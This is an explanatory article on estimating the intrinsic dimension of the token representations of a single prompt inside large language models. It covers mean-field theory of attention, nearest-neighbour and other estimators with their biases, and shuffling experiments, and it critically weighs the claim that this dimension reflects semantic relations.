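# Intrinsic Dimension of the Tokens in a Prompt as Evidence of Semantic Relations

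## The claim and the three kinds of point cloud

When a language model processes a prompt, it represents each word or word fragment as a vector, a long list of numbers. The prompt's intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many independent coordinates are needed to describe those vectors. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues proposed the measure for single prompts and argued that it captures correlations in meaning within the prompt.

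### From a sentence to a cloud of points

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in the prompt "Anna dropped the glass and it broke" is one token, the prompt has seven tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds to every vector a weighted average of information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward step, which adds to each vector a correction that depends on that vector alone. Tokens therefore exchange information only through attention. Because both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

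Before the first layer, the vector for "it" is the same as in any other sentence, except for position information that some models add. A few layers later, attention has added information from earlier words, making the vector a contextual representation. A *token representation* is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer, once it includes information from the token's context. Models that generate text use causal attention, in which tokens cannot draw on later ones, so "it" can draw on "glass" but not the reverse. A *semantic relation* is a link in meaning between particular tokens, such as the link between "it" and "glass" or between "dropped" and its object.

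A *token cloud* is the set of all token representations of one prompt at one layer, treated as points in space. Seven points are too few to measure a cloud's geometry, so Viswanathan and colleagues used prompts of 1,024 tokens. The four models they tested (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B) each have 32 layers and represent each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

The *intrinsic dimension* (ID) of a set of points is the smallest number of independent coordinates needed to describe the points without much loss. For example, a curved sheet of paper in a room has an ID of two. Locating a point on the sheet normally takes three coordinates, but someone who knows how the sheet bends needs only two, the distance along it and the distance across it. The token clouds that Viswanathan and colleagues measured have an ID on the order of ten, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

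### The claim and its two readings

Most earlier work on language models estimated *last-token ID*, the dimension of the set of points formed by taking only the last token's representation from each of many prompts. *Prompt-level ID* is the dimension of the token cloud of a single prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues put typical last-token ID at around 40. They hold that it mainly reflects the mix of syntax and content in the corpus, while prompt-level ID "captures intra-prompt semantic correlations".

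A *semantic correlation* is a statistical dependence, attributed to meaning, between the representations of parts of a text. It doesn't necessarily show which tokens the meaning connects, so the claim has two readings.

On the weak reading, prompt-level ID changes when the relations in a text are broken. Researchers can test this by disrupting a text and measuring the ID before and after. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their prompts and found that the ID rose. Such tests also need to control for everything else the disruption alters.

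The strong reading, that prompt-level ID shows which tokens are related, is much harder to support. A prompt of 1,024 tokens contains 523,776 pairs of tokens, but the measurement yields only one number per layer. That number also depends only on where the points lie, so swapping the labels "Anna" and "glass" in the cloud of the example sentence without moving any points leaves the dimension unchanged. The dimension of one cloud therefore cannot by itself identify "it" and "glass" as a pair. The strong reading could hold only through comparisons, for instance if prompts with the same words but different links had recognisably different dimensions.

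### What counts as a point

The phrase "semantic correlations" comes from work on a third kind of point cloud. In *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data*, Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio (2024) turned each whole passage of Wikipedia text into a single point by joining the representations of all its tokens end to end and keeping only the sign of each number. The dimension of this point cloud is the *passage-level ID*.

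| Cloud | One point | Number of points | Coordinates of a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tokens across prompts | The last token of one prompt | 2,244 | 4,096 |
| Tokens of one prompt | One token of that prompt | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Whole passages | One passage, all its tokens joined | About 7,500 | Vector length times number of tokens |

The counts in the upper two rows come from a comparison by Viswanathan and colleagues on Llama. For the last-token cloud, they took a 20-token excerpt from each of 2,244 texts in the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, and kept the representation of each excerpt's final token. A low dimension here would mean that the excerpts differ in few independent ways, as one would expect if they all came from weather reports. It would not be evidence about links between tokens within an excerpt, because each excerpt contributes only one point.

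Some studies keep one point per text but average over its tokens instead of taking the last. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension in protein and image transformers rises in the first layers and then falls, and that the semantic information of the dataset is best expressed at the end of the first peak. This finding is about semantic information in a dataset, not semantic relations between the tokens of a prompt. Acevedo and colleagues also point out that averaging mixes information from different tokens.

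When each point represents a whole passage, a low dimension can be evidence that parts of the text depend on each other. Acevedo and colleagues compare the dimension of whole passages with the sum of the dimensions of their two halves. If the halves are unrelated, describing the whole takes as many coordinates as describing each half separately, so the dimensions add. If one half completely determines the other, the whole has the dimension of one half. The shortfall from the sum measures how strongly the halves depend on each other.

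This reasoning does not apply to the cloud of a single prompt. Each cloud can be written as a spreadsheet with a row for every point and a column for every coordinate, and a low dimension means that the columns constrain one another. In the passage spreadsheet, each row holds the coordinates of all the tokens in a passage, so dependence between tokens appears as dependence between columns. The spreadsheet for a single prompt has one row per token, so a low dimension means that the 4,096 columns vary together from token to token and the tokens occupy a limited range of positions. A list of a thousand surnames might do that without a sentence to connect any two of them. Viswanathan and colleagues cite Acevedo and colleagues for the statement that prompt-level ID captures semantic correlations, but the cited argument treats passages as points, so the statement needs separate evidence for token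 clouds.

### Tokens as interacting particles

Viswanathan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to study the token cloud. The tokens of one prompt interact at every layer, whereas the last tokens of 2,244 separate prompts never interact inside the model. A line of mathematical work treats the tokens of a prompt as particles. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) treat the layer number as time, so a prompt of n tokens becomes n moving particles. They describe the cloud by its *empirical measure*, the distribution that puts a weight of 1/n at the position of each token. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the system is mean-field, meaning that each token interacts with the others only through this distribution. A token's next position therefore depends on its own position and the arrangement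 of the whole cloud, but not on which token is at which point.

In the simplest version, token i moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ ), where aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩).

Here xᵢ is the token's vector, and the inner product ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is large when two vectors point the same way. The attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to one, and β controls how strongly they concentrate on similar vectors. The projection Pᵢ keeps the token on a sphere of radius one, imitating the normalisation step in real models. Each token therefore drifts towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with the most weight on those that resemble it. Similar tokens move closer together, become even more similar, and form clusters.

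Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, gives the central theorem. If the token vectors have three or more dimensions, then for any β ≥ 0 and almost every starting arrangement, all the tokens converge to a single point. Trained models do not show this total collapse, which the theory explains by how long it takes. Tokens that start in well-separated groups tighten into clusters after a time proportional to β, and the clusters then last for a time that grows exponentially with β before they merge. A real model has a limited number of layers, so it may well stop after the clusters form but before they merge. Geshkovski and colleagues also examined a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, using one randomly chosen paragraph from Wikipedia. The inner products between its tokens became concentrated near one over successive layers, as clustering would predict. This result comes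 from a single prompt, and the model is unusually close to the theory because it applies the same weights at every layer.

Clustering alone does not imply a low dimension. If a ball of points shrinks evenly in all directions, the ratios of distances between neighbours stay the same, so estimators that use those ratios return the same value. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025) provide more direct support in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*. They let β grow with the number of tokens and found three phases. The cloud first collapses quickly onto a low-dimensional subspace, then breaks into clusters, and finally the clusters merge one after another.

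### How far the theory reaches

These results come from a heavily simplified model. An attention step normally uses three learned matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gives to each other token, and the value matrix transforms the information that passes between them. Geshkovski and colleagues set all three to the identity for most of their analysis. They also used one attention head where real models run many in parallel, left out the feed-forward step, and treated depth as continuous. The speed of collapse depends on such modelling choices. Rigollet calculates that, when all tokens start at equal angles to one another, the gap to full collapse shrinks exponentially if normalisation comes after attention, but only as one over time squared if it comes before. The models that Viswanathan and colleagues measured normalise before attention.

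They are also all causal models, while the central theorem assumes that every token attends to every other. With causal attention, later tokens don't influence earlier ones, so order matters and the plain mean-field description fails. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) credit other researchers with a reparametrisation that restores a mean-field form. They prove that the tokens converge to a single cluster when the value matrix is the identity, whatever the query and key matrices. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that for symmetric value matrices whose largest eigenvalue is positive, the tokens end in at most two clusters at opposite points of the sphere, and that on the way there the motion collapses onto a two-dimensional structure. The result generally fails without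 the eigenvalue condition, and Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads in ALBERT that violate this condition.

Training may undo some of this clustering. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) adds a trainable feed-forward network to a noisy mean-field model. In this model, attention first pulls the tokens into a cluster, and the trained network then lets them leave it. Viswanathan and colleagues find that measured prompt-level ID rises to a peak in the early to middle layers, rather than shrinking steadily from the first layer.

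None of the theorems contains a term for meaning. They hold for almost every starting arrangement, including random ones. In one simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 points spread at random around a circle gathered into seven clusters and stayed that way for a long time. Attention of this kind therefore produces a low-dimensional or clustered token cloud whether or not the input is coherent. The result for causal attention counts even more against the strong reading, because in the proof by Nguyen and colleagues the final arrangement lies along the leading direction of the value matrix for any choice of query and key matrices, even though the query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which.

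Meaning could still affect the clusters through the parts of the model that the theory holds fixed or leaves arbitrary. In a trained model, the starting vectors carry information about words, and training on text has shaped the matrices, so the clusters in the long middle stage might group tokens with related meanings. Geshkovski and colleagues mention that attention weights in trained models show patterns related to syntax and semantics, but they set the matrices to the identity to make the mathematics tractable. Karagodin and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the leading directions of value matrices in real models to the meaning of tokens.

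## How the dimension of a token cloud is estimated

The theory of interacting tokens does not predict the dimension of a trained model's token cloud, so researchers estimate it from the positions of the tokens. Most of their methods use the fact that the volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d. Halving the radius therefore leaves a quarter of the volume in two dimensions and about a thousandth in ten. If points fill the space around a token evenly, the number of neighbours within a given distance is likewise proportional to that distance to the power d.

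### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

The simplest method, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each token to its two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017).

Take one token, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the cloud. Suppose that the density of points, the number per unit of volume, is constant out to r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. Now let μ = r₂/r₁. This ratio exceeds a number m exactly when the nearest neighbour lies inside the smaller ball of radius r₂/m, which has a share m⁻ᵈ of the larger ball's volume. Therefore

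P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

Writing m as eᵗ gives

P(log μ > t) = e⁻ᵈᵗ,

where log is the natural logarithm. This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The dimension is therefore one over the average log ratio, and for n tokens the estimate is

d̂ = n / Σᵢ log μᵢ.

The formula no longer contains the density, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios, provided that the density barely changes between a token and its second-nearest neighbour.

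Suppose the log of the ratio between a token's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours averages 0.1 over the 1,024 tokens of a prompt. The estimated dimension is then 1/0.1 = 10, and a typical second neighbour is about 10.5% further away than the first, because e^0.1 is 1.105. The log ratios are modelled as exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation equals their mean. If they are also independent, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√1,024, or 3%, which gives 10 ± 0.3. For a sentence of seven tokens, the same calculation gives an error of 38%.

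The dimension d can also be estimated from the median ratio. Half of the ratios lie above the median, so d is log 2 divided by the log of the median. This formula appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). In a ten-dimensional cloud, the median ratio is 1.072.

Facco and colleagues estimate the dimension d by fitting a straight line. If F(μ) is the fraction of ratios no larger than μ, the theory implies that −log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ, so a plot of the left side against log μ is a line through the origin with slope d. Very large ratios can badly distort the slope. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 6.05 using all the ratios and 22.16 after dropping the largest 10%. The same trimming had little effect on better-behaved data. The estimate for a 14-dimensional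 cube went from 14.09 to 13.91, and the estimate for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions stayed at 2.01. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found in its experiments that TwoNN was among the best of the methods that treat each neighbourhood as flat.

To compute the estimate, a program must find the two nearest neighbours of every token. This search identifies particular pairs of tokens, but the sum uses only the ratio of the two distances.

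### Wider neighbourhoods and the range scaling of 4

TwoNN's small neighbourhood makes it sensitive to fine irregularities in the data. Facco and colleagues showed this by adding slight random noise in 20 directions to 50,000 points on a plane. Random subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct value of two. Larger subsamples gave higher values because their points were so close together that noise accounted for much of the distance between neighbours. The estimate therefore depends on the *neighbourhood scale*, the number of neighbours an estimator uses and so the distance at which it measures the dimension.

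Thinning out the data is one way to widen the scale, but a prompt has few tokens to spare. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, kept all the points and used more distant neighbours instead. Their estimator, GRIDE, takes the ratio μ of the distance to neighbour n₂ to the distance to neighbour n₁, where n₁ is the smaller number. Given the distance to neighbour n₂, the n₂ − 1 closer points are spread at random through the ball inside it, and neighbour n₁ is the n₁-th closest of them. The probability density of the ratio follows from this:

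f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) ].

B is the beta function, here a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, the formula reduces to the TwoNN density, d μ⁻ᵈ⁻¹. To estimate the dimension, a program multiplies the densities of all the observed ratios and finds the value of d that maximizes this product, called the likelihood.

By convention n₂ is twice n₁, and n₂ is called the range scaling. With a range scaling of 2, the estimator is TwoNN in its likelihood form. Viswanathan and colleagues use a range scaling of 4 for their main results, comparing the distances to the second and fourth neighbours. They chose it after computing the dimension of one prompt at range scalings from 2 to 256.

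The number 4 is a neighbour's rank, not a multiple of the distance. Under uniform density, the average log ratio of the distances to neighbours 2 and 4 is (1/2 + 1/3)/d. When d is ten, this is 0.083, so the fourth neighbour is typically only 9% further away than the second. Averaging these log ratios over 1,024 independent tokens would give a relative error of about 2%, slightly better than TwoNN.

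Denti and colleagues report that GRIDE is more robust to noisy measurements than TwoNN. Noise is harder to define in a token cloud than in readings from an instrument, because a model computes its vectors and they have no measurement error apart from rounding. Choosing a wider scale means ignoring small differences between token representations, which may carry information that later layers use.

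### Estimators that use more neighbours

The Levina–Bickel maximum-likelihood estimator applies the reasoning behind TwoNN to the nearest k neighbours of a token at once. Let Tⱼ be the distance to neighbour j. Under uniform density each of the k − 1 closer neighbours contributes a log ratio log(Tₖ/Tⱼ), and in random order these log ratios are independent with mean 1/d. The estimate at a single token x is

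d̂ₖ(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

With k = 20, the error in a single token's estimate is still around a quarter of its value, so most studies average over many tokens. The result depends on which mean they use. Two tokens with local estimates of 5 and 20 have an ordinary mean of 12.5 but a harmonic mean, the inverse of the average inverse, of 8. Taking the harmonic mean is equivalent to averaging the log ratios across tokens and then inverting, and for k = 2 it gives exactly the TwoNN formula. Even on perfectly uniform data, the ordinary mean is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), or by 12.5% for k = 10. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) presents both averages as options.

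TLE, the tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimator, also works by maximum likelihood, but it uses the distances among the neighbours as well as their distances from the central token. With 20 neighbours, this adds 190 distances to the 20 central ones. The extra distances help when neighbourhoods have to stay small, although 210 distances among 21 points amount to far fewer than 210 independent measurements. Viswanathan and colleagues compute a TLE value for each token and average the values over the prompt.

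Expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimates dimension from angles. It builds a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions, with one corner at the centre of the neighbourhood and the others at neighbouring points. It then divides the simplex's volume by the volume it would have if all the edges from the centre met at right angles. Random directions are more nearly perpendicular in higher dimensions, so this ratio rises towards one as the dimension grows. For triangles, its expected value is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.95 in ten and 0.97 in twenty. The last two values are close, so ESS must measure the average angle precisely to distinguish ten dimensions from twenty. ESS is a useful check on the other methods because it does not use ratios of distances. Viswanathan and colleagues found the same qualitative results with GRIDE, TLE and ESS.

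### ABIDE and the choice of scale

All of these methods require someone to choose the number of neighbours. ABIDE, the adaptive binomial intrinsic dimension estimator, chooses it separately for every point. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, draw two balls around each point, with the radius of the inner ball equal to a fraction τ of the outer radius. Under uniform density, a neighbour in the outer ball also lies in the inner ball with probability τᵈ. If k_B,ᵢ and k_A,ᵢ are the numbers of neighbours in the outer and inner balls around point i, the maximum-likelihood estimate has a closed form:

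d̂ = log( Σᵢ k_A,ᵢ / Σᵢ k_B,ᵢ ) / log τ.

For example, suppose the inner radius is 85% of the outer one and the outer balls of a prompt contain 10,000 neighbours in total. If 2,000 of them are also in the inner balls, the dimension is log 0.2 / log 0.85, or 9.9.

To choose the outer balls, ABIDE starts from a TwoNN estimate. Around each point it adds neighbours one at a time, tests whether the density at the point differs significantly from the density at the newest neighbour, and stops before the first significant difference. The test uses the dimension to convert distances into volumes, so ABIDE re-estimates the dimension with the new balls and repeats the cycle. Di Noia and colleagues used five rounds and found that the first two brought most of the improvement. In one example, points scattered slightly above and below a wavy line first appeared two-dimensional. As the estimate fell, the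 balls could grow along the line to sizes larger than the scatter, and the estimate settled close to one.

The choice of scale also changed the results on real data. On 3,823 small images of handwritten digits, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 10.43 and ABIDE estimated 8.05. On the 70,000 larger images of the MNIST digit collection, the estimates were 15.19 and 13.47. With fixed neighbourhoods, Di Noia and colleagues found no range of scales over which the estimate stayed constant, so they had no basis in those results for picking one value as correct. ABIDE also requires a choice, because the threshold of its density test determines how much variation it treats as noise. Di Noia and colleagues leave that threshold to experts in the field concerned.

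*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) runs ABIDE on the cloud of all tokens in a document and then restricts the sums to one word class.

### Tree length and linear measures

The persistent-homology dimension depends on how a cloud fills in as points are added. Imagine a ball growing around every point at the same speed. At first each point is a separate piece, and the pieces merge as the balls meet. Persistent homology is a branch of mathematics that records such changes in shape across scales. The distances between points at which pieces merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. For a finite set of points X, let

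E_α(X) = Σ (edge length)^α,

where the sum runs over the edges of the tree. The persistent-homology dimension of a shape is the smallest α above which E_α stays below a fixed limit for every finite set of points from the shape, however large.

A prompt does not offer unlimited points, so in practice researchers take subsamples of different sizes and measure how fast the tree grows. In d dimensions, n random points lie at a typical distance proportional to n^(−1/d) from their neighbours. The tree has n − 1 edges, so its total length grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d). On a plot of log length against log n the slope is s = 1 − 1/d, and the estimate is

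d̂ = 1/(1 − s).

In a square, the slope is 1/2 and the dimension is two. In ten dimensions, the slope is 0.90, and an error of 0.01 lowers the estimate to 9.1 or raises it to 11.1. *Lizard Brain*, an article on the structure of multi-dimensional datasets, classifies methods that use the length of this tree as graph-based. It also points out that intrinsic dimension has no agreed mathematical definition, which is one reason there are so many estimators.

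Linear measures answer a different question, namely how many straight directions the cloud occupies. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the points vary along them. The PCA dimension is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 90% or more. The participation ratio avoids the cut-off. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i,

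PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

It equals the number of directions when all the variances are the same and falls towards one when a single direction dominates.

A rolled-up sheet shows how linear dimension differs from intrinsic dimension. TwoNN gives two, because every small patch is nearly flat, but containing the whole roll takes three PCA directions. Linear measures can also disagree. Suppose a cloud has a variance of 100 along one direction and a variance of 1 along each of 99 others. Its participation ratio is 3.9, but reaching 90% of the variance takes 81 directions. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, PCA can find at most 1,023 directions, however many coordinates the vectors have.

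### Whether token clouds meet the assumptions

The nearest-neighbour formulas assume independent points, a density that is locally uniform and a surface that is almost flat across each neighbourhood. They also need enough points for the neighbourhoods to be small. Researchers can't check an estimate against the true dimension of a token cloud, which is unknown, so they can only test whether the assumptions look reasonable.

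The calculation makes the ratios of neighbouring tokens dependent, because those tokens share neighbours. For an estimator that counts neighbours in balls, Di Noia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such dependence caused no significant error as long as the average inner ball held a small fraction of the points. Four or twenty neighbours out of 1,024 would meet that condition. The data are also dependent, because successive tokens share context, so a prompt probably contains fewer than 1,024 independent points. The 3% error in the worked example is therefore probably too low.

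Viswanathan and colleagues checked six prompts in Llama for uniform density, using the kind of test that ABIDE uses. Across all layers, the density around the median token was indistinguishable from constant out to about 20 neighbours. This supports a range scaling of 4, which needs uniformity only as far as the fourth neighbour. It supports TLE with 20 neighbours less well, since the uniform neighbourhood is smaller than that for about half of the tokens. A test on so few points can also miss moderate changes in density.

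Viswanathan and colleagues also checked the straight-line relationship that Facco and colleagues use, by plotting −log(1 − F(μ)) against log μ for one prompt at every layer of Llama. With neighbours 1 and 2, the points fell on a line, which is necessary but not sufficient for the TwoNN model to hold. With neighbours 2 and 4, which they used for their main results, the plot was not linear, and they concluded that this scale needs a more sophisticated test.

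The curved plot looks like a failure, but the GRIDE density itself implies a curve. For neighbours 2 and 4 it gives

−log(1 − F(μ)) = 2d log μ − log(3 − 2μ⁻ᵈ).

This curve starts flat at the origin and steepens towards a slope of 2d, so even a perfectly uniform cloud would fail the straight-line test. The appropriate check is whether the observed ratios follow this curve. Until someone makes that comparison, the ratios at a range scaling of 4 are not evidence for or against the model, and the density test is the better evidence for using that scale.

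The estimates are also less reliable for short prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues consider them reliable from about 500 tokens, and they cut every prompt in their main experiments to 1,024 so that differences in length could not affect the comparison. Their evidence for the threshold is indirect, since it comes from a classifier that sorted prompts by their ID and generally did worse on shorter ones. Random error alone would not rule out shorter prompts, because 200 independent tokens would give a TwoNN error of 7%. Bias is the larger concern, because fewer tokens are further apart and each token's nearest neighbours are no longer close to it. Vallisa and colleagues kept only documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words to obtain stable estimates.

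Methods designed for small samples might eventually help with shorter prompts. Granata and Carnevale (2016), in *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances*, connect points into a graph, measure distances along it and fit the distribution of those distances around its peak. They report high accuracy even for very small samples, but they applied the method to images and protein sequences, not prompts.

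### Why high dimensions come out too low

In a high-dimensional cloud, even a neighbourhood of only a few points is large. The table shows this for 1,024 points spread evenly through a ball. The third column gives the radius within which a point at the centre has, on average, one neighbour.

| Dimension | Typical extra distance to the second neighbour | Radius containing one neighbour, as a share of the cloud's radius | Share of the cloud's volume in the outer tenth of its radius |
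|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 3% | 19% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 50% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 71% | 88% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 84% | 99% |

In 40 dimensions, almost every point is near the edge of the cloud and the search for a single neighbour extends across most of it, whereas in two dimensions the nearest neighbour is close and most points are far from the edge. As the search ball grows, more of it covers empty space outside the cloud, so the number of points inside grows more slowly than the radius to the power d. The second neighbour is therefore further away than the formula assumes, which makes the log ratio larger and the estimate too low.

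The number of points needed to correct this grows exponentially with the dimension. Keeping the nearest neighbour at half the cloud's radius takes 1,024 points in ten dimensions and about a trillion in 40. As an extreme example, a cloud of 1,024 vectors with 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates has a true dimension of 4,096, but a rough calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of only a few hundred.

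Estimates can also be too high. Noise raises them, and Facco and colleagues report that TwoNN overestimated the dimension of Gaussian data and of cubes with sharp edges in benchmarks of up to 20 dimensions. The direction of the error therefore depends on the cloud's shape as well as its dimension, so no single correction factor can work for every cloud.

### Comparing one estimate with another

Estimators can differ greatly on the same kind of data. For the 20-dimensional distribution with extreme values, Facco and colleagues obtained about 22 with TwoNN and about 13 with DANCo, a method that also uses angles. Joshi and colleagues applied the Levina–Bickel estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE to last-token representations from 28 language models. Joshi and colleagues obtained values mostly between 5 and 37, but warn that such estimators are often noisy and estimate the underlying dimension only weakly.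 Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that absolute values can change with the estimator and the neighbourhood scale.

If one prompt has an ID of 10 from GRIDE and another has an ID of 12 from TLE, this is not evidence that the first text is simpler. The same caution applies to comparing typical values of about 10 for single prompts with about 40 for last tokens, because the clouds contain different numbers of points and the bias grows with dimension.

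Comparisons between two token clouds are much more reliable when the estimator, scale, model, layer and number of tokens are the same for both. Many biases then shift both estimates in the same direction, so the sign of a difference is more reliable than its size. If one cloud has a much higher dimension than the other, the downward bias will usually shrink the measured gap. A change in density or fine-scale variation could still produce a difference when the dimensions are equal, so even a well-matched comparison needs to be checked at more than one neighbourhood scale.

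## Shuffled and corrupted prompts

The main evidence that prompt-level ID varies with a text's coherence comes from scrambled prompts. A scrambled prompt is well matched to its original because only the text differs.

### Shuffling in blocks

Viswanathan and colleagues cut each 1,024-token prompt into 4^S blocks of equal length and shuffle the blocks, keeping the order of the tokens within each block. The shuffle index S runs from 0, which leaves the prompt intact, to 5, which makes every block a single token. Every version of a prompt contains the same tokens the same number of times.

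| Shuffle index S | Number of blocks | Tokens per block | Share of adjacent token pairs that shuffling can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 256 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 6% |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 | 100% |

In Llama, the average ID of 2,244 prompts peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak was higher when the prompts were fully shuffled. This result first appeared in an earlier version of the work by Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. That version used a range scaling of 2 instead of 4, so the rise does not depend on a single neighbourhood scale. The TLE and ESS estimators gave the same pattern in Llama, and GRIDE gave it in Mistral and Pythia. Shuffling also raised the peak in each of six random prompts checked in Llama, though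 by varying amounts. OPT, the fourth model, peaks later, at around layer 20 of 32 in the one prompt that Viswanathan and colleagues plot for it.

The intermediate block sizes could show which distances in a text matter. At S = 1, shuffling blocks of 256 tokens leaves nearly every sentence intact and rearranges only the larger argument. A sharp rise in the peak there would point to long-range content, while a sharp rise at S = 4 or 5, where shuffling breaks up phrases, would point to local word order. Viswanathan and colleagues applied the intermediate levels to a single prompt, a scientific preprint from the Pile, and found that the peak grew with the degree of shuffling. One prompt is not enough to establish which block size usually accounts for most of the growth.

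To measure how much shuffling changed the text, they compared 50 prompts with their shuffled versions using two standard similarity scores. BLEU counts the short word sequences, normally one to four words long, that two texts share. The BLEU score was 0.99 with blocks of 256 tokens, 0.86 with blocks of 16, 0.42 with blocks of 4 and 0.03 after a full shuffle. BERTScore matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, using contextual representations from a separate language model. It was 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.76 for the same four levels of shuffling.

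Viswanathan and colleagues present these falling scores as a measure of semantic disruption. But BLEU counts only matching strings, and it falls largely because of the block sizes. Cutting a text into blocks of four tokens leaves only a quarter of its four-token sequences whole. BERTScore is closer to a measure of meaning, but its drops are oddly uneven. It falls by 0.10 when four long blocks change places, which leaves almost every sentence readable, and by only 0.04 more when the blocks shrink from 256 tokens to 16. One possible reason is that many BERT-type models read only about 500 tokens, so moving long blocks changes which part of the text the score compares. Neither score distinguishes a text that has lost its meaning from one that has lost only its word order.

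### What the model adds

Shuffling cannot change the dimension of the starting vectors in Llama, Mistral and Pythia. These models use rotary position embeddings, which apply position information only inside the attention step, so a shuffled prompt starts from the same 1,024 points in a different order. OPT is an exception because it adds a position vector to each token at the start, so shuffling shifts the points slightly.

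The rise in ID must therefore come from the layers that mix in context. This is an advantage over comparing two different texts, whose vocabularies would already give them different clouds before the first layer.

Contextual processing covers much more than meaning, though. A prompt of a thousand tokens contains many copies of words such as "the", and all copies of a word start at the same point until attention separates them. Suppose a layer added information only about the token immediately before. In ordinary English, many copies of "the" follow "of" or "in", so those copies would stay close together. After a full shuffle, the copies would follow many different tokens and could spread out in more directions. The token cloud might therefore gain dimensions even though the layer used no information about the meaning of the passage.

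The first version of the study also examined which tokens are neighbours, which intrinsic dimension (ID) does not measure. *Neighbourhood overlap* is the average share of a token's k nearest neighbours that remain among its k nearest neighbours in the next layer. If a token's two nearest neighbours are A and B in one layer and A and C in the next, its overlap is one half. With k = 2, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the overlap in Llama was lower for shuffled prompts than for unshuffled ones around the layers of the ID peak, and statistically similar elsewhere. They found consistent results for k from 1 to 6 and concluded that ordinary text keeps more coherent token neighbourhoods.

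This is only partly independent of the ID result. In a high-dimensional cloud, a token's nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so a small movement can change their ranking, and a higher dimension may by itself lower the overlap. The measure also counts the neighbours a token keeps whether or not they are related to it in meaning, so two commas that stay neighbours for ten layers raise the overlap as much as a pronoun and its referent would.

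Viswanathan and colleagues also measured the angle at each token between its two nearest neighbours, at layer 10 of Llama. The average angle was closer to 60 degrees in shuffled prompts than in ordinary ones. Since the two neighbours are also nearly the same distance from the token, the three tokens come closer to forming an equilateral triangle.

Given that finding, the ID of shuffled prompts may be higher than measured. If the density around a token were uniform, the directions to its two neighbours would be independent, and the angle between them would average 90 degrees in any number of dimensions. An average near 60 degrees would mean that the two neighbours tend to lie on the same side of the token, as they do near the edge of a high-dimensional cloud, where estimates come out too low.

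### Cosine similarity and the correlator

Another measurement in the first version seems to contradict the rise in dimension. In Llama, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's tokens was closer to zero for ordinary text and increased with shuffling. Cosine similarity is one when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular, so shuffled tokens are more aligned with one another even though their cloud has more dimensions.

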